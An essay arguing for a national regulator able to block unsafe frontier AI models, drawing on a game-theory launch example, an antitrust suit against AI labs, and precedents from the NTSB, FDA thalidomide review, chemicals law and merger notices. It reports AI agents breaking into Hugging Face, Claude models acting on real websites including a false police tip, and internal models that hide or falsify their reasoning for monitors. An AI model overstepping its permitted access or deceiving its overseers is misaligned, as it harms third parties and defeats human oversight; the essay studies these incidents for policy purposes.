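Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied its June 2026 framework, concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". By September, Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, wanted a national testing law with "the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

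The case for such a power rests on four premises:

1. Some releases could cause harm that no later penalty can repair.
2. Developers in a race have reason to release anyway.
3. Developers cannot easily agree among themselves to hold back.
4. An agency that knows of the danger but has no authority can only warn.

If all four hold for even one model, somebody outside the company needs to be able to stop it.

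### Harm that nobody can undo

Open weights are the clearest case. A published model is a set of files that widely available software can run. Anyone who downloads the files has the whole model and can use it without further contact with the developer. If the developer deletes the original and withdraws the licence, the copies still work. The developer could make the model require permission from its servers before running, but users could remove that check. They can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer has no way to send them a repair.

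A court order does not solve the problem, because it binds only people whom officials can identify and reach. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and officials somehow recovered 99.9% of the copies, ten would remain, and any of their owners could publish the model again.

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that does not take back what users have already learned from it. Instructions for making a pathogen, for example, remain just as useful. Some harm might also continue by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was forecasting an event much more extreme than anything that has happened so far.

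David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has a good answer to the first premise: a penalty doesn't have to repair the harm if the prospect of paying it prevents the harm. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his view that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime. Europe is about to try stricter liability, under rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. With liability, officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and the release decision is left to the company, which knows the most about its product.

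Liability works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for a catastrophe, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. In the earlier worked example, that limit made a reckless launch profitable. Open weights also make liability harder to prove. An attacker may have altered the model or used it alongside several others, and the victims would have to show which developer's product made the difference.

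Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually adapted to a new technology after a catastrophe, and argue that this may be too late for an AI system more intelligent than people. They examine a scheme in which developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer it as a service. This raises a legal problem in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of rules that block publication in advance. Mark and Scher think that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval process with proper safeguards. They are more worried that the usual rulemaking process is too slow for AI.

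### Two developers and a launch date

The second premise is about incentives, which better information may leave unchanged. In a simple example, developers A and B each have a model ready to launch, and both models have the same dangerous weakness. Both companies know about the weakness and know that repairing it would take three months. If they launch at the same time, now or later, they split a $4 billion profit evenly. If one launches first, it gets $3 billion and the other gets $1 billion. Launching without the repair also costs a developer $500 million in expected lawsuits.

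| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets $2 billion, B gets $2 billion | A gets $1 billion, B gets $2.5 billion |
| A launches now | A gets $2.5 billion, B gets $1 billion | A gets $1.5 billion, B gets $1.5 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $500 million more by launching now. B is in the same position, so both launch and make $1.5 billion each, although each would have made $2 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

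Having to publish its test results would not change either developer's decision unless the publicity cost it more than $500 million. An expected fine above that amount would make both wait, so the example doesn't show that only a veto would work. But the state laws' maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If the first company to launch could win most of the market for years, the necessary fine might be more than the company could pay, and then only an order would hold it back.

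On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at these companies described their situation in much the same way in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a regulator with a veto, so the statement is better evidence for the second premise than for the conclusion.

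One objection is that developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Sacks thinks companies can be left to do this themselves. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls the fears about AI a panic.

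These decisions show that developers do not always give in to competitive pressure. The argument does not require that they always do, because a single developer can release a dangerous model while all the others hold back. If each of five developers had a 90% chance of holding back such a model, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. In practice the decisions are not independent, because a company that has delayed its launch will find it harder to keep waiting once a rival has gone ahead.

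Berkowitz also quotes a more cynical view of the companies' calls for restraint. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei has an obvious interest in slowing competitors that publish their weights. But if Palihapitiya is right, the companies' judgement about which models are too dangerous is even less reliable, and it is harder to justify leaving the decision to them.

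### The antitrust suit

Developers could escape the dilemma by agreeing to wait together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for such an agreement, would have them pause when an evaluation finds dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Something closer to an agreement seemed possible on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

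Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, sets out their case. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, giving subscribers less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, but object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

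Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

Altman does not think the companies need an exemption to begin, and he may be right. The evidence Huamani describes consists largely of public statements: the July petition, Amodei's essay and the replies to it. The suit could easily fail, because four executives who each say the industry should slow down have not obviously promised one another anything.

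Antitrust law could still discourage an effective agreement. To trust each other, the companies would need to agree on which capabilities to limit and for how long, and to check that nobody was cheating. A cautious antitrust lawyer would tell them not to discuss those details. Vague public support for a slowdown carries less legal risk, but it doesn't restrain any company. Even a legal agreement would not cover companies that refused to sign, and a company that signed could keep training in secret.

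A government order avoids most of these difficulties. It can apply to every developer in the country, and companies that obey it are not conspiring with each other. The plaintiffs themselves say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. A public regulator would address his objection to companies making these decisions privately.

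The politicians who wrote the state disclosure laws had asked for the cooperation that the plaintiffs call illegal. In a statement dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws urged the companies to work together. They described coordinated efforts to slow down as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, so they evidently did not expect their own laws to be enough.

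### Who knew about the July break-in, and when

The fourth premise is about an agency that knows of a danger. Officials were in a worse position when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI itself took 11 days to realise what had happened.

Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before the company knew who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the dates on which OpenAI worked out who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers OpenAI's announcement.

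| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI's models begin the attack |
| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown party |
| 19 | OpenAI starts to investigate related activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and discovers that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
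| 28 | OpenAI says that the strongest model involved was for internal use only |

OpenAI said in its announcement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The timeline is consistent with this, but the team found the activity only after the attack was over. On 24 July, Fortune reported that outsiders were pressing for details and that OpenAI would not say when it would provide them.

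A faster reporting rule would have made little difference. If the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois had been in force and had run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. OpenAI might not have had to report at all, because the break-in injured nobody.

Anthropic's incidents took even longer to come to light. On 9 October 2026 the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department had marked the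 tip as spam, so it had little effect, but a more serious action could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

Neither case shows that a veto would have helped, since an agency cannot stop something it has not heard about. Both are better evidence for closer monitoring. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator on site might have noticed the July attack on the first day.

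But an evaluator who notices a danger still has to persuade the company to stop. An official without legal authority can only do the same or warn others. Warnings work on some companies, especially when customers or investors are listening. They are least useful for the most dangerous models, because the agency's evidence may be too dangerous to publish. The developer can then say the agency is mistaken, and outsiders can't judge who is right. With open weights, a public warning may even make things worse, because would-be attackers learn from it which model to download.

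An agency can do a little more than warn. It can pass its findings to officials who already have other powers, such as a state attorney general or those in charge of export controls. California sued OpenAI over the break-in, though not until November. But these powers exist for other purposes, so whether one of them fits a particular danger is partly luck.

### A veto for some releases

The four premises are true together only in some cases. If a developer slightly improves a chatbot that runs on its own servers, it can usually correct a mistake, so the first premise fails. If a test reveals a weak filter that costs little to fix, the developer will probably fix it, so the second premise fails. The argument therefore proves that somebody should be able to stop certain models, but not that every model should need official permission.

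The difference matters because requiring approval for every model delays the harmless ones too. If 20 models a year each had to wait six weeks for permission and one of them was dangerous, the 19 harmless models would be delayed by a total of 114 weeks. A power to stop only the models with alarming test results would avoid much of this delay, as long as the agency could finish testing while the developer was still preparing the launch.

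The argument also doesn't settle who should hold the power, but it does affect when that power has to be used. An order to the developer of a hosted model can still prevent most of the later harm if it comes after launch, but an order about open weights has to come before publication.

### Models that stay inside the company

A veto over releases would not have applied to the strongest model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI described as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The most dangerous models may increasingly be ones that developers never intend to release.

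Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two leading companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The article, which Axios published on 24 November 2026, is based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources say these have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

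Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so nobody can tell what share of the staff agrees with them. But the account fits what the companies have said in public, and the employees work more closely with the models than any regulator does.

They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some dangers, since a criminal could not ask such a model for help with a weapon unless somebody stole it or gave him access. The company could also shut the model down, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the break-in. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would do little about loss of control, because a model can reach other people's computers from inside the company.

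A rule that covered only releases could even encourage developers to keep their best models for internal use. A developer that expected a regulator to block its new model would still have good reason to use it internally, above all for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. A company that refused to use its best model internally would fall behind one that did, so developers would keep competing out of public view. The public would see only the weaker models, and outside researchers could test only those.

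The company could also sell what the model produces without selling access to it. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A developer might use a similar model to design drugs or write software for customers without letting them use the model themselves. This would not count as a release under the usual definition, which depends on making the model itself available. Mills mentions a related idea, in which companies would keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields. Legislators would have to decide how much indirect use amounts to a release.

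Existing and proposed rules deal with internal use unevenly. The state laws require a summary of the risks about every three months, and the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use. Anthropic's framework would require developers' six-monthly risk reports to include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. But its proposed remedies are fines and bans on "deployment". The framework sometimes refers to models that a company "deploys internally", so an agency could argue that a ban extends to them, but a law that covered them explicitly would be better.

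Prior approval fits internal use poorly, so a rule could restrict particular uses instead. It might let staff test a new model on isolated computers but require them to wait before connecting it to the internet or using it to help build its successor.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a rule like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh, its principles for legislation include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but the commitment does not rule out other internal uses.

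Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI systems would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. With the wait that Amodei wants in law, the total would be about 12 to 18 months, assuming that the waits did not overlap with work the company would have done anyway.

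The length also determines whether anyone outside the company could use the time. A four-week government test would fit into 60 days. If it began the day training ended, it would be only half finished when Anthropic's 14 days were over.

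## What happened in other industries

For decades, American law has used different combinations of waiting periods, compulsory reports and vetoes for transport accidents, factory pollution, medicines, chemicals and company mergers.

### Crash investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators can impound wreckage and listen to cockpit recordings, so they have far stronger information rights than CAISI does. They work out the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes to whoever could prevent similar accidents. But the board "has no enforcement or regulatory powers", as it explained in FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. The Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation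 within 90 days, according to the online guide PolicyRisk, but it can decline to adopt it.

Recipients of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 that the board has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008.

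That is a remarkable record for an agency that can only give advice, though the figure overstates the board's influence a little. It excludes recommendations that are still open. The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations in all, and if nobody ever acted on the open ones, the share would be roughly two-thirds. The board also tries to make recommendations that recipients can act on, and some recipients would have made the change anyway.

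Much of the NTSB's advice also goes to agencies that can give orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft, so if an airline ignores the NTSB's advice, the FAA may later order it to comply. CAISI has no partner agency with general power over AI models.

The refusals are concentrated among these government recipients. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered that transport agencies and the Coast Guard had responded unacceptably to 197 open recommendations. The road safety agency accounted for 62 of these, the FAA for 60 and the railway agency for 38. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation into aviation safety, found that advice can remain unresolved for years while agencies weigh its cost against their other priorities.

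The best-known delay in acting on an NTSB recommendation concerns positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before it collides, speeds or passes a signal. The board traces its campaign to a 1969 crash in Darien, Connecticut, and first recommended automatic train control in 1970. Congress made the system compulsory 38 years later, in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. Railways then took another 12 years and spent about $15 billion, and Congress extended their deadline twice, as The Independent reported. NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the system would have prevented.

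Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* disputes the board's account. According to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*, the 1970 recommendation only asked the railway agency to "study the feasibility of" automatic control. A fairer starting point may be 1996, when a collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people and the board told the railway company CSX to install a system. Even counting from then, Congress took 12 years to act.

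Regulators can act much faster on recommendations that cost little to carry out. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Five weeks later the board issued urgent recommendations to move helicopters away from a runway there. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on these recommendations, which cost far less to carry out than refitting the railways.

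The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a limited model for AI because it learns from crashes. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents, each of which provided evidence and made the public want action. A safety agency for frontier models has to persuade people to act before the first catastrophe.

### Publishing pollution figures

The Toxics Release Inventory relies on disclosure alone. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Large industrial facilities must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The inventory itself sets no limits, so a factory that releases a million pounds of a listed chemical complies with it by reporting that amount accurately.

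*Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* reports that in 1988, the second year of reporting, more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of chemicals. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites EPA data showing that releases of the chemicals on the original list later fell by 42%, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds. These figures are not quite consistent, since 1.5 billion is about 30% of 5 billion. The list of chemicals and the rules on who must report have changed repeatedly, so long-run comparisons depend heavily on which chemicals the analyst counts.

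Reported releases have continued to fall. EPA (2024) found that they were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, although releases from manufacturing plants fell by only 9%.

People disagree about how much of this the inventory caused. Its supporters think publicity shamed companies into cleaning up, and there is some evidence for this, as heavy polluters' shares did unusually badly after the figures came out. Bui tested the idea on oil refineries, using data on individual plants and differences between state laws. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not the only cause. Refineries also had to meet binding limits on other pollutants, and the equipment that removes those pollutants often removes toxic chemicals too.

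It is also hard to tell how much public reporting reduced pollution from power stations. Air releases fell by 57% between 2007 and 2017, and EPA attributes the largest part of the fall to electric utilities. Many utilities were switching from coal to cheaper natural gas in those years and faced new limits on mercury, so they would have polluted less even without public reporting.

Still, the inventory is cheap to run, so it would be worth having even if it caused only a small part of the decline. It reports releases in pounds, which probably helped, because a journalist can rank every plant in a state and a manager can compare this year with last year. Some managers may never have added up their own releases before the law required it. Frontier developers' summaries of their catastrophic risks have no common unit, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Pollution also happens every year,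 which gives neighbours and investors time to react, but after a single release of open weights their reaction would come too late to prevent it.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

From 1938, American law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could refuse to allow it. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. OpenAI's plan for compulsory AI testing would likewise let a company release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, but CAISI, unlike the FDA, would have no power to block the release.

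In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a mild sedative that doctors often prescribed for morning sickness and that was already available in some two dozen other countries. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, the application filled four volumes and went to a team of three, including Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had been at the agency for a month. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications. If they missed a deadline, a drug could go on sale without any review.

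Kelsey thought Merrell had failed to prove thalidomide safe. She did not know that it caused birth defects, or necessarily think it was unsafe. At the end of the 60 days she asked the company for "better evidence" and treated the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly while Merrell complained about the delay. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to severe defects in newborns, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

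Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Most of the harm, but not all of it, occurred outside the United States. About 20,000 American patients had taken the drug in a nominal clinical trial, which the law barely regulated. The FDA's power covered sales, so the drug company Merrell could distribute thalidomide widely before getting permission to sell it. A law that covered only the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap for internal use and for early access by selected partners.

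The burden of proof probably mattered as much as the veto. If Kelsey had needed to show that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have had very little evidence in November 1960. Even with the burden of proof on the manufacturer, the drug nearly got through because of the 60-day deadline. A less stubborn reviewer, or one with more applications to review, might have let the deadline pass.

In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Companies had to prove that the drug was both safe and effective.

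This protection made patients wait longer for new drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16 after the amendments. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Doctors also complained of a "drug lag", because some heart medicines reached British patients years before they reached Americans.

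Critics of Peltzman's estimate point out that fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too, where the law had not changed in 1962, so the amendments cannot have caused the whole drop. The disasters that the FDA prevented are also hard to value, because nobody knows which rejected drug would have been the next thalidomide. Even so, requiring proof of effectiveness adds years of trials, and some patients must have died waiting for drugs that would have helped them.

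Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff in return for committing to target dates for its reviews, which then became much faster. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and his colleagues later reported that drugs approved just before a target date had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken a review even when a missed deadline no longer means automatic approval.

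### Forty years of chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also gave the EPA both notice and a power to act, but neither helped it much. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and the agency had 90 days to review it. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* points out that the manufacturer did not have to send any minimum set of health and safety data. A reviewer might therefore know a molecule's structure but have no toxicity tests. To order tests, the agency generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without tests. If the EPA did not act within the 90 days, production could begin.

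Restricting a chemical already in use was even harder. The EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", taking costs into account, and choose the least burdensome way to address that risk. In 1989 the agency banned nearly all products containing asbestos, one of the best-studied carcinogens. A federal appeals court struck down the ban two years later. According to the American Bar Association's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026), the judges found that the EPA had not adequately considered less restrictive measures, such as warning labels or a partial ban.

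After that, the agency had little reason to expect that it could ban a less notorious chemical. It still received notices about new chemicals and still had the legal power to ban chemicals, but for the next 25 years it hardly tried to ban an existing one.

The wording of a court's test can therefore matter a lot. The judges in the asbestos case asked whether "substantial evidence" supported the ban, the standard Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for emergency AI orders. The FRONTIER Act's test for final orders is usually easier for an agency to meet. But the asbestos ban failed largely because the EPA had to rule out every milder remedy, so drafters of AI legislation should worry most about that requirement.

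Congress rewrote the act in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns about weaknesses in the EPA's powers (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The EPA no longer weighs costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It also has deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, beginning with a set of ten. In March 2024, 33 years after losing in court, it banned the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

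Since the 2016 reform, the EPA has had to make a formal decision on the risk of each new chemical before anybody can manufacture it, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A shortage of EPA staff now delays companies, whereas before the reform it let them make chemicals that nobody had properly reviewed. The GAO warned in 2023 that without better workforce planning the EPA would probably continue to struggle to find and keep the staff it needed to meet its deadlines. Two years later the GAO was still asking for a systematic way to manage the agency's performance.

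### Mergers that nobody reported

American antitrust agencies had the power to challenge harmful mergers long before companies had to report them, but the agencies often learned of mergers too late to use it well. Companies completed "midnight mergers" quickly and quietly because courts seldom split up a business once its parts had combined. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes one challenge, to the takeover of a natural gas company, that lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

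The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added a notice requirement to that power. Companies planning a large merger must report it and usually wait 30 days. If officials are worried, they can issue a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait until 30 days after supplying them. The government then has to ask a court for an injunction to stop the merger; otherwise, the companies can go ahead.

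Few mergers get beyond the first stage of review. Companies reported 2,006 in the 2025 financial year, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*, and the agencies issued 41 second requests, about 2% of the eligible total. They took action against 18 deals, including two that companies weren't required to report. Officials can end the waiting period early if they see no problem. In 2001, companies asked for this in 87% of reported deals, and officials agreed in more than three-quarters of those cases, according to FTC (2002).

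A fixed waiting period for AI models would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. Merger review avoids this problem because officials can shorten the wait for harmless deals and lengthen it for worrying ones. A company that is slow to hand over documents also extends its own wait, because the second waiting period doesn't start until it has done so.

A law passed in December 2000 raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001, but did not change which mergers were illegal. Reported mergers fell from 4,926 one year to 2,376 the next, even though the old threshold still applied for the first four months of the second year. This was a useful natural experiment because the agencies could still sue over smaller mergers but no longer heard about them automatically.

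*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers that companies no longer had to report with larger ones that they still did. It also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, since an antitrust investigation was a serious threat only to the first kind. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. Reportable mergers between competitors did not show the same rise. The threat of an investigation had evidently been deterring companies from proposing some mergers.

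Companies may also have hidden deals on purpose. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that after 2001 the number of mergers with an undisclosed price rose by nearly 50% relative to the number with a published price. Lawyers commonly warned clients that an announcement could alert the authorities to a sensitive deal.

Stapp accepts that the change affected merger activity but objects that Wollmann could not show that the additional mergers did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, but those codes are usually far broader than a real market. A funeral home in Ohio would count as a competitor of one in Oregon. Blocked mergers were also rare, averaging 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it, so the study cannot show much about them.

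Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* answers part of this objection with a study of kidney dialysis, for which patients need a clinic close to home. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of these deals. Where a reported deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the government made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. For unreported deals the figure was close to zero, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly. After unreported deals that greatly reduced local competition, survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by four points from 64%.

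Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate depends on a model of how clinics compete and leaves out the companies' reporting costs. But the estimated benefits are about 210 times the government's cost, so they would still exceed it even if either figure were far off.

### When information was enough

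| Case | What officials learn | What they can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport accidents | Nearly everything, after the accident | Recommend changes | Nothing has to change |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly releases, by facility | Publish them | Releases can continue within other laws |
| Drugs, 1938–1962 | The company's evidence of safety | Refuse a drug | Sale can begin after 60 days |
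| Drugs since 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Refuse a drug | The drug stays off the market |
| New chemicals, 1976–2016 | Notice, often without safety data | Restrict a chemical, if they can justify it | Production can begin after 90 days |
| New chemicals since 2016 | Notice, and further data if they need it | Restrict or refuse a chemical | Production cannot begin |
| Large mergers | Notice, and documents on request | Ask a court to block the deal | The merger can go ahead after the wait |

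Information alone worked best when the remedy was cheap. A transport secretary could change helicopter rules within days, but railways resisted a system that eventually cost $15 billion. The fall in toxic releases fits this pattern, since factories can often cut some waste at little cost and sometimes save money on materials. In the earlier calculation of whether a developer would buy a safeguard, better information likewise led to cheap repairs but seldom to expensive ones.

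Information also worked better when another body could compel action. The FAA can turn the NTSB's advice into a rule, and refineries in Bui's study faced binding pollution limits as well as publicity. It is therefore hard to find a clear case of information working by itself. The NTSB's 82% came in industries that other agencies already licensed and inspected, though advocates of disclosure for AI sometimes cite it as if advice alone had produced it.

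The merger and chemicals cases come closest to separating the two kinds of authority. In 2001 the antitrust agencies lost notice of smaller mergers but kept the power to sue, and investigations of those mergers nearly stopped. After the asbestos ruling, the EPA kept receiving notices but had little usable power over existing chemicals, and bans nearly stopped. The merger evidence is much stronger, because Wollmann had comparison groups and the chemicals law had other weaknesses. Still, both cases suggest that an agency with only one kind of authority will achieve little against a company with a lot to lose.

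### What the vetoes cost

The downside of a veto depends mostly on how many harmless products it delays. Every new drug has had to wait for approval since 1962, but under merger law, about 98% of reported deals go through without a second request.

Suppose AI developers submit 20 models a year and a thorough review takes ten weeks. Reviewing every model thoroughly would cause a total delay of 200 weeks. If every model instead gets a two-week check, and officials ask for another eight weeks only for the two most worrying, the total falls to 56 weeks. The second system works only if a two-week check can pick out the right two models.

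A regulator's veto can change what companies do even if it is rarely used. The count of 18 merger actions in 2025 excludes deals that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge. Even a failed challenge can change a deal. In March 2025 the FTC sued to block a takeover involving the two largest makers of certain coatings for medical devices. It lost, but the suit had already prompted the companies to sell part of one coatings business. An AI developer that expected a review might likewise repair its safeguards before submitting a model, so the number of blocked releases would be a poor measure of what the agency achieved.

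The people harmed by a veto are often hard to identify. Nobody could name the patients who died because a good drug arrived three years late, so newspapers could not photograph them as they did the children harmed by thalidomide. This gives drug officials a reason to be too cautious. A slow AI agency would probably do less harm of this kind, because people could keep using last year's models while they waited, whereas some patients have no older drug to take.

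### Speed, numbers and testing

AI moves much faster than any of these industries. A six-week wait uses up about 1% of the commercial life of a drug that sells under patent for 12 years. If a frontier model leads the market for four months, the same wait uses up about a third of its lead. Developers therefore have a stronger case than drug companies for firm deadlines. But the slow remedies used in these industries would be even less useful in AI. The train control mandate took 12 years even by the shorter count, and an AI rule that took that long would arrive after the technology it was written for was obsolete.

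Far fewer companies build frontier AI models than report to the EPA or the antitrust agencies. The EPA collected reports from more than 22,000 facilities in 1988, and the antitrust agencies receive about 2,000 merger notices a year. Perhaps five companies build the most capable models. An AI regulator could know each of them well and even keep staff in their offices, which would be impossible for the EPA. But it would see few cases, so it would learn slowly which warning signs matter, and each case would involve a rich company with political influence.

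Wollmann's results also show a risk of using thresholds. Legislators exempted smaller mergers because they assumed that only large ones could do much harm, which was wrong in industries with many small local markets. AI laws with computing-power thresholds rest on a similar assumption. If a developer finds a way to build a dangerous model below the threshold, it would have a reason to stay below it, and the agency may never hear about the model.

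The greatest difference between drugs and AI models may be in how they can be tested. Drug companies can run controlled trials that compare patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. Evaluators of biological risk from AI have only stand-in tasks. Some advanced models also reportedly mislead the people who monitor them, which a drug cannot do.

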